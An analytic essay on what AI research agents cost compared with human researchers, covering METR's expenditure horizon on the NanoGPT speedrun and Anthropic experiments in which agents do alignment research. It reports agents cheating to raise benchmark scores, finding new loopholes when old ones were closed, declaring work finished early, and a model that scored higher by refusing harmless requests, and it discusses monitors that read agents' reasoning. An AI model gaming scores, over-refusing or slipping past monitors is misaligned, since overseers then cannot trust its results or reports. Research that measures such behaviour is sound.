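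Evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per attempt lengthened the horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. The budget grew twentyfold and the horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of task length rose from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million. As in 2025, an agent's hourly cost rises as it approaches its limit. But the slope between those two points is about 0.65, far above Ord's cut-off of 0.1, so these models were not close to saturation.

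At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, with no discount for repeated text, 50 million tokens cost $250. On a 14-hour task, that is about $18 an hour, or $22 an hour after adjusting for an 80% success rate. A model priced five times as high would cost about $112 an hour after the same adjustment, which is close to Ord's figure for an engineer. The discount for repeated text would cut both adjusted rates sharply. On this evidence, a 14-hour cybersecurity task was probably affordable in 2026, though that depends heavily on the model's price.

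AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum grew in proportion to the time a person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 1.0, tokens per human-equivalent hour stay constant, while at 0.7 a task ten times as long needs five times the tokens, so the hourly amount halves. This counts against the idea that longer tasks must cost more per hour.

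It is not a full answer to Ord, because counting only the cheapest success leaves out the failed attempts, and the models that can do the longest tasks may cost more per token. AISI's own rough figures, of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, also seem to imply a steeper rise, since a working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares six models from three generations, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in software, mathematics and medicine. Each attempt was given between 5 and 30 million tokens. The newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. The paper attributes the gains between generations mainly to this improvement at large budgets, and less to newer models using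 fewer tokens. Similarly, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a largest useful budget that grows over time and a gain per token with no consistent trend.

So the cost of a record-length task has probably kept growing, as Ord expected, but the tasks have also grown longer, and the evidence that each hour of work is getting more expensive is weak. The results also vary by field. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can test their own work, for example by running code. If so, a larger budget may do little for an agent that has to judge whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is convincing.

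In July, METR (2026) published newer cost curves in dollars for a single problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, covering models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The curves show how much faster the training became for each dollar spent, so they do not give an hourly rate directly. The best agents beat people at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones, much as the 2025 curves would suggest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest generation of models could change this pattern.

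## Finding the budget at which people become the better buy

An hourly rate suits work with a clear end, such as a program that either runs or doesn't. Much research has no such end. A training method, for example, can always get a little faster. For this kind of work, it is useful to compare how much improvement the same sum buys from an agent and from a person. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does.

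### The crossing point and the best place to stop

METR measures an expenditure horizon by comparing two curves of progress against spending that share a starting point. For the first, it gives an agent a large budget and records its best result at each level of spending, counting both tokens and experiment compute. For the second, it estimates what people would spend to make the same progress. The horizon is the amount of spending at which the curves cross. Unlike METR's time horizon, which counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, this method measures partial progress.

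Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 of labour, and an invented agent performs as follows:

| Spent on the agent | Speed-up so far | Cost of the same speed-up from people | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.4% | $1,000 | $750 |
| $500 | 0.7% | $1,750 | $1,250 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | $3,250 | $0 |
| $5,000 | 1.35% | $3,375 | −$1,625 |

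This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,250. A team that spends that much on it saves nothing, because people would have done the same work for the same money. The best place to stop is around $1,000, because the next $1,000 buys only another 0.2%, which people would deliver for $500.

METR calls the largest gap between the two costs, here $1,500, the cost saving. On a chart it lies where the agent's curve has the same slope as the human line, so that an extra dollar buys the same improvement from either. METR wrote out both definitions in a follow-up note. Let s_A(x) and s_H(x) be the improvements that an agent and a person achieve for x dollars, and let s_H⁻¹ convert an improvement back into its cost in human labour. Then:

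expenditure horizon = the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

cost saving = the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

METR thinks the cost saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but it reports the horizon because the horizon is easier to explain and estimate. The two are close when an agent makes nearly all its gains early. If the hypothetical agent had reached 1.3% for $50 and then stopped improving, its horizon would still be $3,250 and the saving would be $3,200.

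The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on an agent. With $5,000, the invented team would get 1.35% by spending it all on the agent, or 2% by spending it all on people. If it spent $1,000 on the agent and $4,000 on people, it would get about 2.6%, provided the agent's work did not make further gains harder for people to find.

Some pairs of curves never cross. If the agent is behind at every budget, its horizon is zero. If it is ahead at every budget, there is no finite horizon, and METR points out that an agent in that position across all of frontier AI development would meet many definitions of automated AI research. A simpler measure, the human cost of a fixed result divided by the agent's cost, still works in that case. When curves with similar slopes do cross, a small error in either can move the crossing a long way.

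### What a 1% speed-up costs in human labour

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy fastest on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported 142 hours for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and related discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. Because the model's total for the six records was 37% below what the contributors reported, METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives roughly 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

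The Decoder reported that both approaches had arrived at roughly 16 hours. The two estimates are not independent, because the model's correction factor comes from the interviews. The model's estimates also suggest that a 1% gain took about as much work when the record was three minutes as when it was a minute and a half, and the contributors had the same impression. METR found this surprising, since good ideas ought to get scarcer, and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. But the steady trend justifies plotting human effort as a straight line over the small gains that the agents made.

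The height of the line is much less certain. METR puts the correction factor between 1.07 and 2.62. For 10 hours at $150 an hour, that gives about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. Individual records vary more. One took five hours and gained 1.3%, or about $580 per 1%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, or about $8,000 per 1%.

The estimate leaves out some human work, which makes that work look cheaper than it is and the agents' horizons look shorter. The contributor who spent about 500 uncounted hours on background thinking set 18 records. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. If other contributors did the same, the true figure would be closer to $5,000 per 1%. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) also warned of survivorship bias, since the public record shows only the ideas that worked. The estimate therefore excludes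 people who tried and never set a record, though this group may not be large, since the ten leading contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up.

### What the agents achieved with up to $10,000 each

METR ran six models once each, starting from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains its model in 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. METR's software prompted the agents to keep going because they often declare the work finished without trying very hard. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested similarly declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own review tool had rejected the paper again.

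Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will pick some that were just lucky. METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of between $600 and $3,300.

The two best agents were Opus 4.8, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, with a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate for human work, the $10,000 available for each run would have bought a 4% speed-up. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at 1,650 hours, or about $250,000, and concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on its progress.

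Some of the gains were not usable. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the official code, to review them. The maintainer would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked Opus 4.8's largest gain, a shorter training schedule that gave more of its steps to the final stage, on longer texts, and GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, which worked only because the agent had tuned it so closely to this contest. The maintainer described most of the other rejected changes as "fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of that sort.

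METR's horizons include rejected changes, while the human line uses only records that the maintainer accepted. If only the mergeable share counts, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 about 0.5%. People would charge about $2,250 and $1,250 for those gains, so the horizons could be no higher than those amounts.

### How far the horizon depends on the human line

METR recalculated the two best horizons under lower and higher assumed costs of human work. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost per 1% gives the speed-up the agent had reached when people became the better buy.

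| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speed-up at crossing | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speed-up at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR defends the measure by arguing that the ranking of models and the speed-up at the crossing should both be fairly stable. That holds between the two higher assumptions, but at $1,000 GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead and both agents fall behind people almost immediately. The $14,400 horizon is also more than any run was allowed to spend, so it must depend on an assumption about how Opus 4.8 would have performed with more money.

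The table's speed-ups let readers estimate the horizon at a different cost of human work. If human work costs $5,000 per 1% speed-up, roughly the figure that includes the contributor's background hours, Opus 4.8's speed-up at the crossing must lie between 1.32% and 1.44%. Its horizon would then be about $6,600 to $7,200, roughly double METR's headline number, but the progress it could make before people became the better buy would hardly change.

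### Whether the test was fair to the agents

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of costs, which is about what one would expect if METR paid for all 32 GPUs for the full five days. That is 3,840 GPU-hours, or $7,680 at $2 an hour. By contrast, both human contributors did most of their work on a single GPU, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR thinks a leaner set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, and the arithmetic supports this. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached its full 1.5% speed-up for almost nothing, its horizon would have been 1.5 times $2,500, or $3,750, compared with the measured $3,300. But a leaner set-up could change the cost saving a great deal. Suppose 80% of the first $3,300 went on experiments and a better set-up would have needed a quarter as many. The same speed-up would then have cost $1,320, saving a team almost $2,000 on work for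 which METR's set-up saves nothing.

Other evidence suggests that agents can use GPU time without much benefit. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a language model with up to 1,000 GPU-hours, and those that used more GPU time did not produce models that people rated more highly. People preferred the model from an agent that used 19 GPU-hours to those from two agents that used about 1,000 each. Because these were different agents, the result does not show how well any one of them would have done with less GPU time.

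Leaving out the people's GPU costs also favours them slightly. The two contributors set 18 and 8 records, and their GPU costs come to roughly $170 to $500 per record, compared with about $3,600 in labour for an average record. Including GPU costs would raise the human line by 5 to 14%, to at most about $2,850 per 1%.

Running each model only once is a bigger weakness. METR's error bands reflect the noise in timing each solution, but not the chance that another run of the same model would have found different ideas. Total gains were only 1 to 1.5%, so one more or one fewer good idea would move a horizon by hundreds of dollars.

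The starting point probably made the agents look worse. METR expects agents to find less to improve in code that other agents have already improved. By April, four of the speedrun's records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and at least one of these came before record 78. One of the four agents had found a setting that the code had ignored for months without anyone noticing.

However, when METR started agents from the older record 12, Opus 4.7 proposed applying later records that it knew from its training data, and METR left those runs out of its results. None of the models showed knowledge of anything after record 78, although METR cannot rule out that their developers had trained them on the speedrun itself.

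METR did not test people working with agents. The Decoder calls this the most common arrangement and its omission perhaps the study's biggest gap. A researcher who chose well when to use an agent should beat both curves, but METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI help than without it. Testing this would take an experiment comparing researchers with and without agents, which METR says would be difficult to organise.

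### What newer models might change

The best model METR tested, Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest. The AI company Prime Intellect has run agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change little besides the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model after each step. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours to cut the best result from a human baseline of 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $2 an hour, that 2% improvement took $28,000 of chip time. But the chips would otherwise have been idle, so the opportunity cost may have been close to zero.

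Prime Intellect later tested newer models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps against a human record of 2,600. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap, Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. This suggests that repeating METR's test would give longer horizons, though Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs and doesn't report what the same progress would cost with human researchers.

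Agents have done much better than the human solution on some problems. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks on making AI software more efficient, with 12 or 24 hours for each. Claude Opus 5.5 designed a way to compress the working memory of video-generating models by a factor of about 20, compared with about 7 for a published method designed by people. If people could not match that at any reasonable price, there would be no budget at which they become the better buy. But nobody measured what people would achieve with further effort, so the result does not give a horizon.

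### Why an agent's returns fall faster than a person's

An agent that finds $2,500 of improvements for $1,000 may not find another $2,500 if a team runs it again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

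Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_A and x_H the spending on agents and people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which a dollar spent on each finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then:

λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Agent spending x_A appears only in the first term, so no amount of it can bring the total below 1 − λ.

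An invented case shows the consequences. Say the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_A at 1/10,000 and r_H at 1/100,000. It is worth paying the agent until an extra dollar finds as many apples from either, which happens at:

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H))

In this example, the team should switch from the agent to people after spending $13,500. By then the agent has picked 22% of all the apples, while people would have picked 13% for the same money. Spending another $13,500 on the agent would add about 6 percentage points, while spending it on people would add about 10. The expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent alone and people alone would have picked the same amount, is much higher, at about $34,000.

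In this model, a person removes the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar whether or not an agent has been at the tree. METR's cost saving depends on this assumption. Cunningham and Shetty also acknowledge that they leave out how people direct their search and the scarcity of compute for experiments. Their predictions match the L-shaped curves that METR saw in July, in which agents made quick gains early and much slower ones later.

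Their estimates from earlier evidence were more favourable to agents than the speedrun result. In one passage they estimated that agents in March 2026 could do about a week of professional labour on such problems, and in another about a month. At $150 an hour, that is $6,000 to $25,000. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours, or about three working days. The speedrun may be a hard case for agents, since many people had already worked on it and agents had already found some of the easier improvements.

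Cunningham's view in *Expenditure on Agents* (April 2026) is that the most useful general claim is that agents' returns have a lower elasticity than people's at every level of spending. Elasticity here is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. He separates this from the stronger claims that agents have a lower ceiling than people, or that they cannot do a task at all if they cannot do it cheaply. Those are hard to test because they depend on what agents could do with enormous budgets. The speedrun supports the weaker claim. The best agents were still improving after thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending adding a roughly similar amount, but people would have made the later gains for less.

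The note contains no measured elasticities, but *Infrathon* allows a rough estimate. In the second half of the time, 135 of its 150 runs improved on their best score, and the median gain among runs with a positive score at the halfway point was about 3%. A 3% gain from doubling the time implies an elasticity of about 0.04. This treats hours as spending and the score as value, and neither is quite right. Gains varied a lot, and 33 runs gained more than 10%. Hu and colleagues found that, for the same chip time, the best of four shorter runs did about as well as one long run on the smallest components but reached only 77% of the long run's score on complete systems.

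### How small spending can accompany large value

Cunningham uses the elasticity to explain why a company might spend little on agents that are worth a lot to it. Let V = f(E) be the value that the company gets from spending E on agents. It chooses E to make f(E) − E as large as possible, so it stops where an extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value, that is, where f′(E) = 1. The elasticity of any such curve is:

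ε = f′(E) × E/V

At the best level of spending, f′(E) is 1 and drops out, which leaves:

ε = E/V

The ratio of spending to value equals the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.1, the company spends 10 cents for each dollar of value it gets from agents.

The invented agent in the first table fits this rule. The best stopping point is $1,000, where the agent has produced a speed-up that would cost $2,500 from people, so its elasticity there is 0.4. People's progress follows a straight line, with an elasticity of 1, so in this accounting their work is worth exactly what it costs. A team that spends $1,000 on the agent and $4,000 on people puts 20% of its money into the agent but gets 38% of the value from it. The agent's share of the budget is therefore only about half its share of the value.

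The result assumes, as Cunningham states in the note, that agents' output adds to people's output. That isn't quite true in the apple-picking model, because people could have picked the low apples too. If the hypothetical agent disappeared, the team could have people do its $2,500 of work at an extra cost of $1,500. This equals the cost saving, and it is the better figure for what the team would lose.

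The derivation also assumes that the company can buy as much agent time as it wants. A team with a fixed compute allocation may have to stop earlier, when another dollar of agent time would still produce several dollars of value. If the invented agent had to stop at $250, it would have produced $1,000 of value, and spending would be 25% of value instead of 40%. The next $250 would have produced another $750. A small agent bill can therefore mean either that the agent has little left to find or that the team has run out of compute.

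## Testing the comparison on alignment research

The speedrun tests how well agents can make training faster. Alignment teams need to know whether similar economics hold for their own problems, and two Anthropic experiments help answer this. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. In August, it reported on agents that tried to fix ten known faults in small models. Both reports give the cost of the agents' work and compare the results with people's.

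### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Nobody can test that directly yet, so researchers study a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisors and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. At worst, the strong model learns to copy the weak model, including its mistakes, and at best it learns from the labels what the task is and does it as well as if the labels had all been correct.

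Wen and colleagues score a method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the same student reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of examples right and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25.

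The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher and student were both small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, and left the rest to the agents. The agents never saw the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

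Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive but called some "alien". Their example of an alien method kept only the half of the training examples whose teacher labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples, and it scored 0.75.

### What the $18,000 bought

The agents' run cost about $18,000 in API calls and compute, or $22 per agent-hour. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days put in 112 hours, or $16,800 at $150 an hour. The totals are close because an agent-hour cost about a seventh as much as a researcher's hour, and the agents worked about seven times as many hours.

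If the two results had been equally good, the agents would have failed the wage test at any wage below about $161 an hour. Their advantage lay in how much each dollar achieved, and its size depends on what they get credit for:

| Way of counting | Cost | PGR | PGR per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $16,800 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| Agents, credited with the whole result | $18,000 | 0.97 | 0.054 |
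| Agents, credited with what they added | $18,000 | 0.74 | 0.041 |
| People and agents together | $34,800 | 0.97 | 0.028 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the first, because the agents started with the researchers' working versions of the earlier methods. In that comparison, the agents achieved about three times as much per dollar as the people did.

The human figure is uncertain. It leaves out the researchers' own GPU time, and "two authors spent 7 days" could mean seven days in total, which would lower the cost of their time to $8,400 and the agents' advantage to about 1.5 times. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and nobody measured what the same two researchers would have achieved with another $18,000. Estimating an expenditure horizon requires measuring human performance at many levels of spending, and this experiment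 measured it at only one.

The agents' figure probably understates the cost of the whole project. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without the different starting points. According to Anthropic, those agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a PGR a little under 0.7. If that run cost about as much as the first, the two together cost roughly $36,000, not counting the many development runs before them. The vague starting points were a very good use of people's time, though, because they can't have taken long to write and account for about 0.3 of the final PGR.

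### Whether the result carries over

The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test data into practice data, and they found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. A more basic problem is that the server needed the correct labels to compute a PGR. In the situation the experiment imitates, where people supervise a system that outperforms them, nobody has those labels, so agents could not get scores showing which of their methods work.

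The best evidence against pure overfitting comes from two tasks the agents had not worked on, checking mathematics and checking code. The researchers could adjust a method's settings for each new task but not the method itself. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which is still about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are less accurate for code.

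The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues name had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well short of 0.97. They suspect that it failed because of how they applied it. The method depends on how strongly the untrained model prefers one reply to another, and they had tried only the simplest way of eliciting that preference.

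One failed transfer is weak evidence about the other methods, but it affects the cost per accepted result, which depends on what a team would accept. A team that wants new ideas about small models got several for $18,000. If the team wants to improve the model it sells, its one attempt has failed, so it can't calculate a cost per accepted result, and its total spending now also includes the engineers' time and the production compute for the trial.

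### Ten faults in small models

The August experiment, by Chen and colleagues, was broader and cost less. It gave each of ten faults that public benchmarks already measure to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The models being repaired had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the repaired model covers:

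share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of all n shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore has to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero.

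Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in API inference. Five agents working for the full 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, so inference for one fault costs at most $960. Training each method takes half an hour on one GPU, which costs $1 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault, so training adds $44 to $221.

| Fault | Methods tried | Gap closed | Inference and training, at most | Cost per point closed |
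|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stand-in for the goal) | 44 | 96% | $1,004 | $10 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | $1,123 | $14 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | $1,111 | $14 |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | $1,112 | $17 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | $1,130 | $19 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | $1,169 | $21 |
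| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | $1,122 | $27 |
| Hallucination (claims the source does not support) | 200 | 40% | $1,160 | $29 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | $1,148 | $29 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | $1,181 | $45 |

These are upper limits, since a team stops early when its scores level off, as the reward hacking team may have done after 44 methods. Even at its upper limit, the most expensive repair in the table cost less than eight hours of a researcher's time.

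August's rate of $4 isn't directly comparable with April's $22, which includes the compute for experiments. If the April agents also used about $4 of tokens an hour, around 80% of their cost went on compute, much like METR's agents on the speedrun. The August loop kept the token bill down by starting each new method in a fresh session, with notes on earlier attempts in a file, so the model never had to reread a long history. On the deception fault, a team produced one method for every 88 agent-minutes, and for at least 30 of those minutes the agent had little to do but wait for training.

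Averaged over the ten faults, a run reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter. If the methods came at a steady pace, that quarter took about $240 of inference, and the remaining $720 went toward the last 20% of the score.

That last fifth may not have made the models any safer. Chen and colleagues also audited some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over a multi-turn conversation and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The evidence is limited, with four audited methods for each of the two faults, but by this measure a team that stopped at the middle of the ranking would have lost little.

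### Thirty human ideas

The 28 outside researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea, which at $150 an hour costs up to $1,200, more than the inference cost for a whole team of agents. Anthropic's researchers then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

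The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the five agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. That is 32 agent-hours, or about $128 of inference. But on three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average, or $172.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison is less fair than these sums suggest. The people wrote down an idea and never saw a result, whereas the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. The agents' number is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflates it.

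On deception, the size of the agents' lead over people depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In Anthropic's chart, the agents close 85% of the gap and the people close 20%. The first number averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages six individual ideas, good and bad. Anthropic reports in the text that the agents' best method beat the best human idea by 20%. Since the agents' main run closed 82% of the gap, the best human idea must have closed about 68%.

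The two leading deception methods share a core technique. Both train the model to answer under pressure the way it answers a plain question, using its own honest answers as training examples. The agents' contribution was to refine this technique over many rounds, which is the work where they are cheapest relative to people. A person supervising the same 163 rounds at half an hour each would need about 80 hours, or $12,000.

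Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they did not, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas to try on jailbreaks did not help either. The ideas kept the search varied for about the first 20 methods, but the agents then drifted back towards the same family of techniques.

In April, different starting points made a large difference, which seems to conflict with this result, but those starting points were vague. Wen and colleagues also tried specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and these worked much worse than the vague directions. On problems of this kind, spending a few minutes pointing agents in different directions may help more than spending a day designing a method for them.

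### What the $960 leaves out

The $960 covers only the agents' tokens. Every method was also scored on benchmarks, each of which had to finish within about half an hour. A suite of three benchmarks that each took the full time would cost $3 per method on one GPU, or up to $489 for the 163 methods on deception. Some benchmarks use another model as the judge, which adds API calls. Four further agents surveyed the literature before each run.

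The human labor went into the benchmarks. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. If each example or response took two minutes to read, which is a guess, this would take 100 minutes and cost $250 per benchmark. Each fault needs three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on and another that they never see, so checking its suite would cost $1,000 to $1,500, as much as the agents did. Another team could reuse the suite for free, but only until models improve and the tasks become too easy.

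Policing the agents also adds to the cost. In some runs of both experiments, agents broke the rules to get a higher score without a better method. The April team found and disqualified such entries, but none of its members had predicted how the agents would cheat, and when the team closed one loophole, the agents found others. In August, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of them winning methods.

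Discarding 2.4% of the work wastes about $23 of a $960 run, but finding that work costs more. One monitor read the code of every method before training, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. After the run, a third went through every transcript, with a further full reading of any that looked suspicious. If all this monitoring used a quarter as many tokens as the agents, it would add $240 per fault. The cost could rise with better agents, because the monitors rely partly on the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning still tends to reveal an attempt, but Anthropic warns that this may not hold for future models.

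For deception, the agents' tokens, the training, the maximum scoring cost and a guess at the cost of monitoring add up to about $1,850. A day of a researcher's time to study the winning method brings the total to around $3,050. The six human ideas on deception cost up to $7,200 before anybody implemented them, and the best of them did somewhat worse than the agents' winning method. The agents pass the wage test comfortably here, even after their cost has roughly tripled.

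It is less certain whether a team would accept the repaired models. In the first version of the August paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner claimed that the methods worked "while preserving general capability". The revised version drops "reliably" from the title and says "largely preserving". The appendix reports that scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten repaired models, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These models still passed the experiment's check because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to tell a drop of that size from chance. A company that planned to release the model would want a larger test, and might reject some of the winners.

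### How the bill grows with the model

The experiments were cheap because the models were small. Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and worked on ten safety problems at once. Each run used twelve agents, with eight GPUs per agent, for seven days. That comes to 16,128 GPU-hours, or about $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At $4 per agent-hour, the agents' tokens would add about $8,000, so compute would cost about four times as much as inference. In the small-model runs, inference cost more than compute.

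Each run therefore cost about $40,000, not counting the GPUs used for scoring. The agents submitted 341 versions of the smaller model and 227 of the larger, or about $118 and $178 per attempt, compared with about $7 on the deception fault. They submitted the best version of the 72-billion-parameter model with 80 hours left, and nobody could have known then that the last $19,000 or so would produce nothing better.

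The rules also excluded the highest scores. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best permitted version closed 21.6% of the safety gap, while a rejected version closed 48%, mostly by refusing more harmless requests. On the larger model, the best permitted version closed 38.7%, and 90 of the 227 attempts failed a check, nearly all for the same fault. The share of attempts a team accepts depends as much on its other requirements for the model as on the agents' skill.

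In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This was the closest either experiment came to the work of a developer's own safety team, and it went much better than the April transfer. Its cost is hard to estimate, because the agent's tokens were presumably a small expense next to training and auditing a model of that size 50 times. The 65% also comes from the same kind of audit whose score the agent was trying to improve.

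### Problems that have no score

Both experiments suited AI agents unusually well. The April problem had a single objective score. Chen and colleagues chose faults that have public benchmarks, then picked the model with the most room to improve on each one. The models were small enough for an agent to try something new every hour or two.

The automatic score guided the agents' search and separated the good methods from the bad at the end. Without it, people would have to do both by reading the work. If a researcher spent ten minutes judging each of the 163 deception methods, that would take 27 hours and cost about $4,100, over four times the cost of the agents' inference. At an hour each, which is more realistic for a research result, judging would cost about $24,000. A team could not afford 163 attempts at that price, and the agents' advantage came from the number of attempts.

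Shorter experiments matter for the same reason. Some faults may show up only when a model works by itself for days. If each test took eight GPUs for two days, testing one method would cost $768 and testing 163 would cost about $125,000. Chen and colleagues expect this sort of alignment work to move more slowly than capabilities work, where feedback is easier to get.

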